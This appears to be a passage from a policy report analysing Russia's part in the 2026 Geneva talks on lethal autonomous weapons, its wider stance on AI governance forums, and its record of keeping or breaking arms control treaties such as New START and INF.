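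Some of the weakening came early. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* describes a January consultation at which observers welcomed the draft overall but found several gaps (Acheson, 2026). The draft treated legal reviews, testing and training as recommendations instead of obligations. It left out language on predictability, traceability and reliability that delegations had agreed earlier. One paragraph would have let states develop and acquire prohibited weapons for training and for work on countermeasures. The chair said he had taken that paragraph from the treaty on cluster munitions, but participants objected that he had left out the treaty's reporting duties.

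The chair's team had therefore cut much of the disputed vocabulary from the text five months before Russia objected to it in June, so the June paper cannot have caused its removal. The chair may have been drafting to avoid objections he already knew about.

Support for negotiations grew in the meantime. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, just over 40 states wanted to negotiate on the basis of the draft at the start of the March session. By the end of the week more than 70 did, after a group of African states joined them. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of the convention's 128 parties among them, a narrow majority.

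When the final session opened on 31 August, Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure only if the group handled observers as it had in March. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia's warning about accusations from observers also covered regional organisations, and its delegate said the arrangement would not set a precedent. The chair took note and moved on because he had the room for only thirty more hours and did not have time to debate procedure. The question would come up again at the next meeting.

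By the last day, American and Russian opposition had put the outcome in doubt (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). The group adopted its report that evening only after the late cuts that Austria complained about. Løvold calls the result heavily watered down and blames both the United States and Russia. Their shares of the responsibility are hard to separate because each benefited from cuts that the other demanded.

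Delegations had argued a year earlier about whether consensus justified such concessions. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, Austria warned that a poor definition, adopted only for the sake of consensus, could damage the subject for decades, while the American delegate thought the group could have both quality and consensus. The September report kept a usable description of the weapons, so the outcome Austria feared most did not occur. The lost paragraphs had more effect on what an instrument would require of armies than on how it would define the weapons.

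### The dispute over observers

Two proposals for a negotiating mandate were circulating before the review conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer of Peru, the incoming chair of the committee responsible, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. Five days later, he and the conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, started consulting delegations privately.

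Russia then opened a separate fight. On 12 and 13 November the parties to two of the convention's existing protocols, on explosive remnants of war and on mines and booby traps, held their annual meetings. Both ended without even adopting an agenda, as Løvold reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026). Russia had set three conditions for its consent:

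- observers would speak only in a single segment at the end of the day;
- they would speak "in a non-politicised manner";
- if any state party reported a breach, the whole segment would stop.

Russia's target was the European Union, which has attended as an observer since 1995 and has used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Russia's delegate accused the EU of abusing that status. Ireland, which held the EU presidency, replied that the conditions amounted to an advance veto over what observers say. Germany argued that they would let one delegation take over the powers of the conference president. Britain said that a slot at the end of the day implied that observers had nothing to add. The United States and Panama also objected.

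The conditions would have done little to silence criticism of the war, because all 27 EU members are parties to the convention and can condemn Russia under their own names. Campaign groups and the ICRC, which have no seat of their own, would have lost much more. Observers would also have become cautious about naming a country's weapons if any state could end the whole segment. Moscow may have intended this or only wanted to punish the EU, but either way it threatened a conference on autonomous weapons without mentioning the weapons.

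Weekend talks failed to settle the dispute over observers, and on Monday 16 November Russia blocked the conference's agenda. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that the dispute had disrupted the meeting from the first day. Delegations were debating the mandate by Tuesday, when Pakistan said that the decision would determine whether the convention remained credible. But Russia's objections had taken up part of the five-day conference, and much of the later bargaining took place in closed meetings.

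### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Schialer's proposal started from a strong position. A clear majority backed it early in the week, and a dozen states wanted the one-year deadline. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the midpoint of the conference that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, JURIST reported. The text then changed as follows, by Løvold's account:

| Time | Text on the table |
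|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with every operative part in square brackets, which mark wording that is not agreed |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
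| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

On Thursday, the bracketed alternatives included "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol". The "framework protocol" puzzled delegates because the convention is already a framework for protocols.

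Before the last exchange, the majority had therefore given up the most important point, a commitment to binding law, to win over both Russia and the United States. In the narrower dispute of the last ninety minutes, Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed.

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly told others that Moscow had not authorized him to agree to negotiations of any kind. Some delegates suspected a two-level game, in which a diplomat bargains with foreigners and with his own capital at the same time and uses the limits set by one to win concessions from the other. Whether or not he was telling the truth, the other delegations could get his consent only by weakening the text.

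The Russian delegation probably arrived with instructions that ruled out negotiations but allowed something less. It was able to accept "elaborate" soon after 2:00 a.m. in Geneva, which was 4:00 a.m. in Moscow, when a new decision from a ministry would have been hard to get. This is a guess, because the story of the instructions comes from hallway conversations and Russia has not published its own account of that night.

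### What the expert group may now do

The conference gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons systems. According to JURIST's summary of the draft final document, the group will write substantive provisions and recommend whether the parties should adopt a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The parties postponed that choice until the drafting is finished.

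Russia could therefore use its veto again to block the expert group's agreement on the text, the group's recommendation of a protocol, or the parties' decision on that recommendation.

The change of verb matters less than it seems from the headlines, because the expert group has been told only to write an instrument, which could be a protocol or a set of guidelines. A mandate to "elaborate" can lead to a treaty, as it did with cybercrime. In 2019 Russia sponsored the General Assembly resolution that created a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted that convention in December 2024. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention.

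The new mandate goes further than earlier ones. The group was to elaborate "possible measures" in 2021 and to formulate elements of an instrument in 2023. Now it is to produce the instrument, so a delegation will find it harder to argue that the group has no authority to write a complete text.

The Swiss foreign ministry made this kind of comparison when it called the outcome a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion. Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026) presented the decision as the start of a path towards an international agreement. Thöni also pointed out that the consensus rule had prevented an immediate treaty mandate. ABC News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or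 half empty. In NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), negotiators said the deal was better than nothing and proved that UN disarmament could still function.

The critics compared the result with what most parties had asked for that week. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate for a binding instrument. Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, complained of two more years of delay. On his international law blog, Ziegler (2026) gave a more neutral verdict, summarized in the title of his post, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

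The Swiss are right that the mandate's wording has advanced, but the critics have the better argument about its likely result, because nothing in the new wording makes Russia or the United States more likely to accept a protocol in 2028. Switzerland had reason to present the conference it presided over as a success, and campaigners who want to move the talks elsewhere have reason to call it a failure. The two views can be tested fairly in 2027, when the group has to decide whether its text contains obligations. If delegations again spend the first days arguing over who may speak, the critics' view will look stronger.

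### Would a treaty mandate have passed without Russia?

Press accounts differ on who was to blame. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, attributes the block to Russia. ABC News reports that advocacy groups complained of obstruction largely by Russia, while JURIST blames both American and Russian opposition. All three accounts can be accurate because the two governments stopped different things.

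The United States openly opposed binding rules. The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a Reuters report published on the first morning, listed it with Russia and Israel among the military powers that opposed negotiations, arguing that existing law was sufficient. During the week, American diplomats argued for voluntary norms. Washington and Moscow had both made clear earlier that they preferred open-ended discussions, and guidelines instead of a protocol. Even if Russia had not attended, a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol would very probably have failed.

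The text of 2:00 on Saturday, however, had already left open whether the instrument would be binding, and the reported objections to it came from Russia. Without Russia, the conference might well have agreed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. This is not certain, because the Americans had no need to object while the Russians were doing so. Still, the Americans had praised the September draft's handling of prohibitions and regulation, so they should have been able to accept those words.

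Russia was mainly responsible for the procedural obstruction. No reported American demand stopped the two meetings before the conference, and the United States opposed the conditions that stopped them.

European governments played a smaller part in the resistance than they once had. France and Germany have moved a long way since they proposed a political declaration, and most EU members joined Brazil's call for negotiations in August. Britain stayed out of that call and Poland backed the American draft articles, but neither appears in accounts of the last night as a state that held out against the text. The available evidence suggests that both had doubts about a treaty but did not stop others from negotiating one.

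China did not lead the opposition either. Unlike Russia and the United States, it avoided voting publicly against negotiations, and nobody has reported a Chinese objection that changed the November text. But China wants to ban only a narrow category of weapons, and it may have welcomed the weaker mandate.

Russia could have blocked a treaty mandate, but so could the United States. If Russia alone had changed its policy, the mandate would probably have been better worded and the conference calmer, but there would still have been no commitment to a treaty.

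### Ways round the veto

Supporters could first try to call a conference on a new protocol under Article 8 of the convention. The 66 parties that Stop Killer Robots counted would be just enough to do this, and Russia could not block it. But the conference would follow the practice of deciding by consensus unless the majority was willing to break with it and vote. If it did, Russia, the United States and others would dispute the result and might leave the convention and its existing protocols.

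The General Assembly could start negotiations of its own. A group of states would propose a resolution that sets up a conference, names its subject and adopts rules that allow voting. A majority would be enough to pass it. Russia and the United States could attend, argue and vote, but neither could block the outcome. States negotiated the nuclear ban treaty this way. The Assembly approved the talks in December 2016, and states adopted the text in July 2017.

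In October 2026, 163 states voted for negotiations inside the CCW, some of them precisely because it includes the main military powers. A resolution to move the talks to New York would lose several of those states, but it would still have a good chance of passing, since it could lose 60 and have more than 100 left. Moving the talks would also give a vote to states outside the CCW.

A **separate treaty process** would need no UN decision at all. States have done this twice after disappointing results in the CCW:

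1. In May 1996 the convention's parties adopted a protocol that restricted anti-personnel mines but did not ban them. That October Canada invited other governments to return to Ottawa within about a year to sign a ban. Austria drafted a text, states negotiated it in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed a vote, and 122 of them signed that December.
2. In November 2006 a review conference failed to agree on negotiations about cluster munitions. Norway invited interested states to Oslo, where 46 of them committed themselves in February 2007 to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008. They adopted it in Dublin in May of that year.

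In both cases governments had to accept the aim before they joined the drafting. This prevented opponents from diluting the text, but they also felt no duty to follow it. The Oslo process succeeded partly because one government was willing to host and fund it. In November Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a similar "parallel process" on autonomous weapons. No state has yet taken on the role of hosting and funding one.

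Supporters can prepare for this without leaving the CCW. They could work on their own text while the expert group meets, and use the prospect of a stricter treaty to put pressure on the group. But having two forums could give Russia an excuse to say that its opponents had abandoned the expert group, and give governments that are unsure about a treaty an excuse to put off a decision until 2028.

### What a treaty would be worth without the main powers

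The mine and cluster munition treaties are the best evidence, and they support both sides of the argument. The cluster munition treaty has 112 parties, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (2026). Russia, the United States and China have joined neither treaty, but the mine treaty's members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled anti-personnel mines, and the legal trade in them almost disappeared. The United States bought no new anti-personnel mines for many years, which suggests stigma can influence a state that never signed.

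The war in Ukraine showed the limits of this influence. Russia has used cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines extensively there. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024, although Ukraine belongs to the mine ban treaty. Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty in 2025, and the threat from Russia has also led states to withdraw from the mine ban treaty.

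A treaty on autonomous weapons would face this problem sooner. Drones are already central to the war, and the states nearest to Russia are buying more of them. Ukraine is unlikely to give up software that Russia keeps. There would also be no stockpile to destroy. An inspector can count mines in a warehouse, but an engineer can make a legal drone illegal by changing its software.

The treaty could still affect supply. The mine ban forbids members to help anyone do what it prohibits, and a similar clause could require them to control sales of parts more strictly. Swiss membership would help, because Swiss companies rank second among makers of the processors Bondar counted. But the gain would be modest, because American companies, which rank first, would be outside the treaty, and resellers already get such parts past sanctions.

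A treaty that clearly banned autonomous attacks on people would most affect countries that have not yet bought weapons capable of them. It could shape what their armies order, what their police may use and what their companies export. It would also give courts, investors and allied governments a standard for judging weapons made elsewhere. The treaty would give people in Zaporizhzhia very little protection as long as Russia stayed out.

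## What does Russia want from AI governance beyond autonomous weapons?

A few days after refusing treaty negotiations in Geneva, Russia won a vote in New York on an AI resolution it had drafted. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, passed it by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Kommersant named Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors and reported that the full Assembly would consider the text in December.

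The resolution has 13 points and excludes military uses. According to Sputnik's Chinese service, part of Russia's state media, the resolution opposes making AI the exclusive privilege of a few states or companies and calls for wider access for developing countries. It also requires respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. In June Russia had called human rights law counterproductive in talks on military AI, so it evidently accepts human rights requirements only for civilian uses.

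Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reports that Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy UN ambassador, accused Western governments of using pretexts to delay decisions, especially on technology sharing and development aid. But Western governments don't reject the subject itself. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, and the United States co-sponsored it. Russia's text drew opposition either because of its wording on monopolies or because Russia wrote it.

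### The quarrel over REAIM

Russia's main complaint is about the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), where governments, companies and researchers discuss how armies should use AI. The Netherlands hosted the first in 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, and did not invite Russia. South Korea hosted the second in 2024 and Spain the third in February 2026. Each produced a non-binding document that governments could endorse.

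Vorontsov told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in 2025 that these meetings took place without the overwhelming majority of UN members. He expected the organisers to present agreements reached "behind closed doors" to everyone else for formal approval. In its June 2026 working paper, Russia called the summits destructive. It also objected to the word "responsible", because nobody has settled who judges whether a state's use of AI is responsible, or by what criteria. Russia suspects the leading countries would write standards that suit themselves and hold back "undesirable" countries.

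Some of this is fair. A government that had no part in drafting a standard has reason to resist when others treat that standard as the starting point. Excluding Russia also meant the summit participants never tested their principles against the army with some of the most recent experience of using AI in war.

The claim about membership is exaggerated, though. Eighty-five countries, 44 percent of UN members, attended the 2026 summit. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, advised all three hosts and designed regional consultations in 2025, so countries outside the West had some chance to influence the work.

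The REAIM summits have also struggled to impose anything. Only 35 of the 85 countries endorsed the 2026 document. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) found that the document left out three of the five core recommendations of the summits' own expert commission, and that a fourth summit was uncertain. Neither the United States nor China, which sent a delegation to Spain, signed it, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

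In 2024, the Netherlands and South Korea took military AI to the General Assembly with a resolution that asked every government for its views. This was the best test of Russia's complaint, because the resolution offered the inclusive discussion Russia had asked for, even though Russia could also call it the formal approval stage it had warned about. Russia voted against the resolution, then submitted its views as the resolution had invited it to.

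### Choosing a forum

Russia prefers the UN Disarmament Commission for military AI questions that the expert group on autonomous weapons does not handle. In the June paper, Russia called the commission "ideally suited" to the subject. All UN members belong to the commission, which makes recommendations by consensus but cannot negotiate treaties.

The commission sometimes produces results. It agreed on recommendations about conventional weapons in 2017, its first in 18 years, and about activities in outer space in 2023. But its work is easy to block. In 2019 Russia prevented it from opening its formal session after the United States refused a visa to Vorontsov, the head of the Russian delegation. Russia had a legitimate grievance, since the host country should admit delegates to the UN, but the dispute left every other member without a formal session.

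Russia's positions on the available forums are as follows:

| Forum | How it decides | Russia's position | Reason Russia gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group on autonomous weapons | Consensus | Supports | Main developers take part |
| Disarmament Commission | Consensus, recommendations only | Supports | All states belong |
| Global Mechanism on information security | Consensus | Supports, for cyberattacks that use AI | Specialised body |
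| Conference on Disarmament | Consensus | Opposes | Already deadlocked |
| New working group on military AI | States would have to agree rules | Opposes | Cost and organisation |
| Security Council | Vote, with a Russian veto | Wary | Western states predominate |
| REAIM summits | Governments endorse a text or decline | Opposes | Limited membership |

Russia has for years favoured intergovernmental bodies that decide by consensus. That makes its preferences more consistent than critics suggest when they call this forum shopping, or picking whichever body is most likely to give a state the result it wants. Its objection to the Conference on Disarmament, where it has a veto, shows that a veto alone does not satisfy it.

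Russia's arguments against the alternatives are less consistent. It says that a new working group on military AI would cost too much while the UN is short of money, yet it proposed one on information security in 2018. It also insists on consensus for military AI but was content to have its own AI resolution adopted by majority vote.

Russia's complaint about the Security Council is weaker still. In September 2026 Alexander Repkin, another deputy ambassador, warned that Western members might use the Council to impose their approach on everyone, according to RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026). Western members can choose what the Council debates, but Russia can veto any resolution that would make their approach binding.

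Repkin also praised the expert group's September report for its working definition of autonomous weapons and its "parameters" for human control. He said it would be unwise to undermine the work in Geneva. Two months later Russia stopped that work from becoming treaty negotiations. Judging by this record, Russia chooses forums mainly because they cannot act without its consent. Developing countries' lack of a voice is a real problem, but it doesn't explain why Russia rejects processes that would include them.

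### The main test: information security

Russia has done more to build international institutions in information security than in any other field. It first raised the subject at the UN General Assembly in 1998. For years small groups of government experts handled it, and in 2015 one group agreed on eleven voluntary norms. Under two of these norms, states should not damage other countries' critical infrastructure through cyber operations that violate international law, and should not let attackers use their territory.

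In 2018 Russia proposed an Open-Ended Working Group, open to all UN members. The UN General Assembly approved it 119 to 46, with 14 abstentions. The United States and its allies opposed it, partly because they feared that Russia would use it to replace the voluntary norms with a treaty that legitimised state control over information. They backed a new expert group instead, and the two groups ran in parallel for a time.

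The main fear did not come true, because the first working group reaffirmed the 2015 norms and the second, which met from 2021 to 2025, kept them. Vorontsov counts four consensus reports from the second group, even though it worked during the war in Ukraine. The group also launched a global directory of national contacts, which was Russia's idea. Governments name diplomats and technical specialists whom others can reach during a computer attack. If a hospital network is attacked from servers in another country, officials can ask that country to check the servers before they assume that its government is responsible.

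The group also agreed on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. Russia gained several things it had wanted:

- decisions by consensus on procedure as well as substance;
- a way for governments to limit the role of non-governmental organisations;
- a permanent place to argue for binding agreements, though no commitment to negotiate one.

Campaigners and companies had reason to worry about their access to the working group. In 2022 Russia blocked more than two dozen organisations from it, including associations of technical specialists who deal with attacks, and Ukraine blocked several Russian organisations.

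The talks also weaken Russia's case against the word "responsible", because Russia joined the consensus on the 2015 norms of "responsible State behaviour". It can reply that those norms came from a UN process in which it took part, but then it is objecting to who writes the rules rather than to the word. States could address that objection by drafting the same principles in a forum that Russia accepts.

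There is little sign that the process restrained Russian hackers. On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly endorsed the norms, hackers cut electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over this attack and NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and did billions of dollars of damage worldwide. In February 2022, about an hour before the invasion, an attack that Western governments attribute to Russia disabled satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

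The attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, is a more direct test of the working group. In December 2023, five months after the group agreed on how the contacts directory would work, the attack cut off service to about 24 million customers. Ukraine's security service blamed the same Russian military unit. Russia denies conducting such operations.

An agreement meant to protect critical infrastructure did not stop repeated attacks on it, and it provides for no inspections or penalties. Its norms might have prevented other attacks, though nobody can observe this. The wartime cases are partly a matter for the law of armed conflict, and Russia is not the only state to have sabotaged infrastructure through computers. The directory may still be useful between governments that want to avoid a misunderstanding, but it would do little about an attack that a government ordered.

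### The cybercrime convention

Russia got a binding convention on cybercrime after an initial vote much like the November 2026 vote on the AI resolution. In 2019 the UN General Assembly approved Russia's proposal for a drafting committee by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions. Five years later it adopted the resulting convention without a vote, and Russia signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. A divided first vote therefore doesn't mean a Russian initiative will fail, although press accounts of the AI resolution mention no comparable drafting committee.

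The convention obliges members to outlaw acts such as hacking and online fraud and to help one another collect electronic evidence. Members can also request evidence about other serious crimes, which the treaty defines as those with a maximum penalty of at least four years in prison. Human rights groups and technology companies warned that governments could abuse this provision. A government could, for example, set a four-year penalty for criticising the army and then ask another country for a critic's messages.

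Other states limited the danger by removing most of the political offences in Russia's 2021 draft, including ones related to extremism. A member may also refuse a request if it believes the aim is to punish someone for political opinions, but a government friendly to Moscow might still hand over the messages.

Russia attended these negotiations, accepted large changes to its draft and signed the resulting convention, which is good evidence that it can work constructively towards binding law. However, the convention gives Russian police new ways to obtain evidence abroad and places few limits on Russian military hackers. Rules on military AI would restrict Russia's army, so Russia is less likely to compromise on them.

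### BRICS and China

The Pact for the Future, which UN members adopted in September 2024, called for the UN's newest AI bodies, a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. Russia tried to amend the pact to stress non-interference in states' internal affairs. The General Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider the amendment, and Russia distanced itself from the pact.

Even so, Russia let the UN General Assembly create both the scientific panel and the dialogue between governments by consensus in August 2025. The panel's forty scientists assess evidence about AI, and governments use the dialogue to compare policies. Both bodies cover only civilian AI, as Russia prefers, and neither can impose rules. In February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the panel's members.

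Russia still doubts that such cooperation can be equal. In July 2026 Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov called it worrying that the United States and China held most of the world's AI capacity. The headline of RT's *Алимов назвал настораживающей концентрацию 90% ИИ-мощностей в двух странах* (2026) puts their share at 90 percent, which matches the estimate for supercomputers cited earlier. Russian diplomats usually direct this complaint at the West, but Alimov also included China, Russia's most important partner.

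The BRICS group, named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, offers Russia a friendlier audience. At a summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, BRICS leaders issued a statement on AI that put the UN at the centre of governance and called for respect for sovereignty and fair access to technology. Russia agrees with these positions, but Brazil, which chaired the group that year, led the drafting. In December 2024, Putin announced a network of AI associations from BRICS and other countries. The network could help researchers work together, but Russia has few chips to share with them.

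China has more to offer than Russia and runs its own AI diplomacy. It published a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, which Russia welcomed in a joint statement in May 2024. The two governments had held talks on military AI earlier that year. According to the South China Morning Post's *Russia and China compare notes on ‘military use of artificial intelligence’*, neither had joined an American-led declaration on military AI that 46 countries had endorsed.

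In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation based in Shanghai. Its stated purposes, such as sharing technology with developing countries, are close to Russia's. But China designed the organisation and makes most of the models and chips that members would want from it, so Russia could have only a secondary role. In their statements of autumn 2026, as the Russian press reported them, Repkin, Alimov and Chumakov all pointed to the UN and did not mention the Shanghai organisation. Russia has a veto in the Security Council and decades of experience in UN committees, which probably give it more influence than a seat in a Chinese organisation would.

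Russia leads on information security, where it created the forum with China's support. It mostly follows China on civilian AI. Both governments oppose American dominance, but China is more flexible on military AI. It endorsed the first REAIM document, still attends the summits, and has promised human control over nuclear launch.

### How Moscow talks about dangerous AI

Putin has long described AI as a source of power. In 2017 he told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. He added that a monopoly would be undesirable and that Russia would share its knowledge, as it had with nuclear technology.

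Putin came closer to the idea of a limit in February 2024, in an interview with the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson. He said that nobody could stop AI research, just as nobody could have stopped gunpowder. But he expected states to negotiate rules once people recognised that uncontrolled AI or genetic research threatened humanity, and he pointed to agreements on nuclear weapons as the precedent. He thus accepted both the danger and the need for a treaty, which is useful to anyone who wants Russia to join an agreement. However, he named no threshold, date or institution, and he placed the negotiations in the future.

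Russian diplomats also warn of AI's dangers, though seldom of a model that escapes human control. Dmitry Polyanskiy, then a deputy ambassador, told the Security Council that AI could affect the stability of the whole international system, according to The PHInsider's *Russia Sounds Alarm Over AI’s Negative Impact On Global Stability* (2026). He was also concerned about inequality between nations. The Russian broadcaster Channel Five reported that Russian diplomats warned in November 2026 of unpredictable consequences if radicals obtained military AI.

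The Foreign Ministry commented on "superintelligence" in October 2026, but mainly on the word itself, which President Donald Trump had ordered to replace "artificial intelligence". Sputnik's *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that Alimov called the change a departure from human-centred AI and from human control over important decisions. Most of his criticism was about American dominance, sanctions and the digital divide. Vesti.ru's *В МИД РФ отреагировали на решение Трампа дать ИИ новое название* (2026) reported that he offered an alternative based on sovereign equality, non-interference, and developers obeying national laws. None of these would stop a company from training a dangerous model in a country whose laws allowed it.

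The nuclear comparison can equally support building AI rather than limiting it. In late 2025, Alexander Vedyakhin of Sber likened countries with their own large language models to a new nuclear club and said Russia should belong to it.

Russia's position on AI is also hard to reconcile with its position on nuclear weapons. The nuclear non-proliferation system allows five states to have the weapons, requires inspections in the others and controls exports. Russia is one of the five and has defended that system for decades. On AI, it is among the countries that lack the technology, and it demands equal access. In the June paper it rejected "discriminatory export control mechanisms" and "arbitrary international oversight" of military AI. Limits on frontier AI modelled on nuclear arms control would probably need some form of export controls and international oversight.

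In the June paper, Russia is still willing to discuss confidence-building measures, autonomy in the use of force, AI that directly supports combat operations, and the line between civilian and military AI. It wants any exchange of information to be voluntary, and it would leave the regulation of private companies to each state.

### Guterres and the Manchester Compact

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to create global AI safeguards within a year. He repeated the main points to the Security Council the next day. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he wanted common baselines for frontier systems, common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, and a framework with independent oversight that would hold companies accountable.

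Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, spoke the same day, apparently in the same debate. According to Lenta.ru, he said that the UN Charter, international law and the responsibility of states remained valid despite new technology, and that AI could not build bridges between the parties to a conflict. In the reported remarks, he neither accepted nor rejected Guterres's framework.

Russia would probably like the UN setting and dislike the independent oversight. In the June paper it opposed international efforts to make private companies comply with international law, though that paper concerned military AI. It might take a different view of civilian models, since the companies Guterres wants to hold to account are mostly American, and Moscow complains of their dominance too. A Russian counter-proposal might therefore support duties for those companies while keeping inspectors out of Russian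 laboratories.

A week after Guterres's first call, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of major economies in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. No Russian response had been reported by early December.

Relations between Britain and Russia are a poor basis for agreement. Reuters' *Kremlin says UK Burnham's decision to stir up anti-Russian sentiment* (2026) reported that in September the Kremlin called Burnham short-sighted for using a UN speech to accuse Russia of spreading disinformation. Britain also invited China but not Russia to its AI safety summit in 2023. Excluding Russia will be harder this time because it belongs to the G20, whose leaders normally adopt declarations by consensus. If Moscow objected, Britain could weaken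 the text, record the disagreement, or offer the compact for signature outside the G20, which could lead Russia to complain again that others had written the rules without it.

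## When has Russia kept, broken or left arms control agreements?

Russia has destroyed thousands of weapons under treaties it signed, and it has secretly broken treaties it defended in public. Its record, including the Soviet Union's, is the best available evidence of when Moscow would obey limits on AI.

### Strategic missiles

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed their first limits on long-range nuclear missiles. They also signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against such missiles on the theory that neither side would keep adding missiles if the ones it had could get through. Each side watched the other by satellite, and in 1983 the Americans spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. Moscow claimed for years that it was for tracking spacecraft, but in 1989 admitted the violation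 and agreed to dismantle the radar.

The START treaty of 1991 made deep cuts and added inspections on the ground. Its successor, New START, entered into force in 2011 and allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. A satellite can see a silo but can't see how many warheads the missile carries, so inspectors checked as follows:

1. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and bombers, each with its own identification number.
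2. Inspectors arrived at a missile base at short notice and learned how many warheads each missile there was supposed to carry.
3. They picked one missile.
4. The base's crew opened its nose and put covers over the warheads to hide their design.
5. The inspectors counted the covered objects.

The treaty allowed ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons. If Russia had put extra warheads on one missile in ten, inspectors checking ten missiles a year at random would have had a 65 percent chance of finding at least one of them in the first year (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and a 96 percent chance within three years.

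Russia gained a good deal from New START. It could retire ageing Soviet missiles knowing that the American arsenal would shrink too, and it kept its standing as the nuclear equal of the United States. Both countries met the treaty's limits by the February 2018 deadline.

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, saying that sanctions on flights and visas kept its inspectors out of the United States. President Vladimir Putin suspended the treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine and Ukrainian attacks on Russian bomber bases. The treaty had no clause that allowed a suspension, but Putin promised to stay within its numerical limits. Russia seems to have roughly done so. The US State Department judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit at times in 2024, but had not exceeded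 the treaty's limits on a large scale.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no treaty that limits the Russian or American nuclear arsenal. Putin had offered to observe New START's main limits for another year if the United States did the same. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Donald Trump turned this down and let the treaty lapse without trying to negotiate a successor.

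### The missile that flew too far

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846, while inspectors watched. Moscow gave up more missiles, but in return the United States removed its Pershing IIs from West Germany, which could have hit Soviet targets within about ten minutes. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided.

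In 2014 Washington accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and later identified it as the 9M729. By the American account, Russia first fired the missile from a fixed launcher to a distance of well over 500 kilometres, a test the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then fired the same missile from a truck to less than 500 kilometres. Each test looked legal by itself, but together they showed that Russia had a missile with a range of more than 500 kilometres that it could launch from a truck.

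Russia said the missile's range was 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it showed foreign officers the launcher and the tube that holds the missile. American officials did not attend, because seeing the tube would not show how far the missile could fly. The United States left the treaty that August.

Better evidence came in October 2025, when Ukraine's foreign minister confirmed that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine. An unnamed senior Ukrainian official said Russia had launched it 23 times since August, and a Ukrainian military source said one missile had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. That reported distance is two and a half times the range Russia had declared, although the treaty no longer applied when the missile was fired and Russia could have changed it since 2019.

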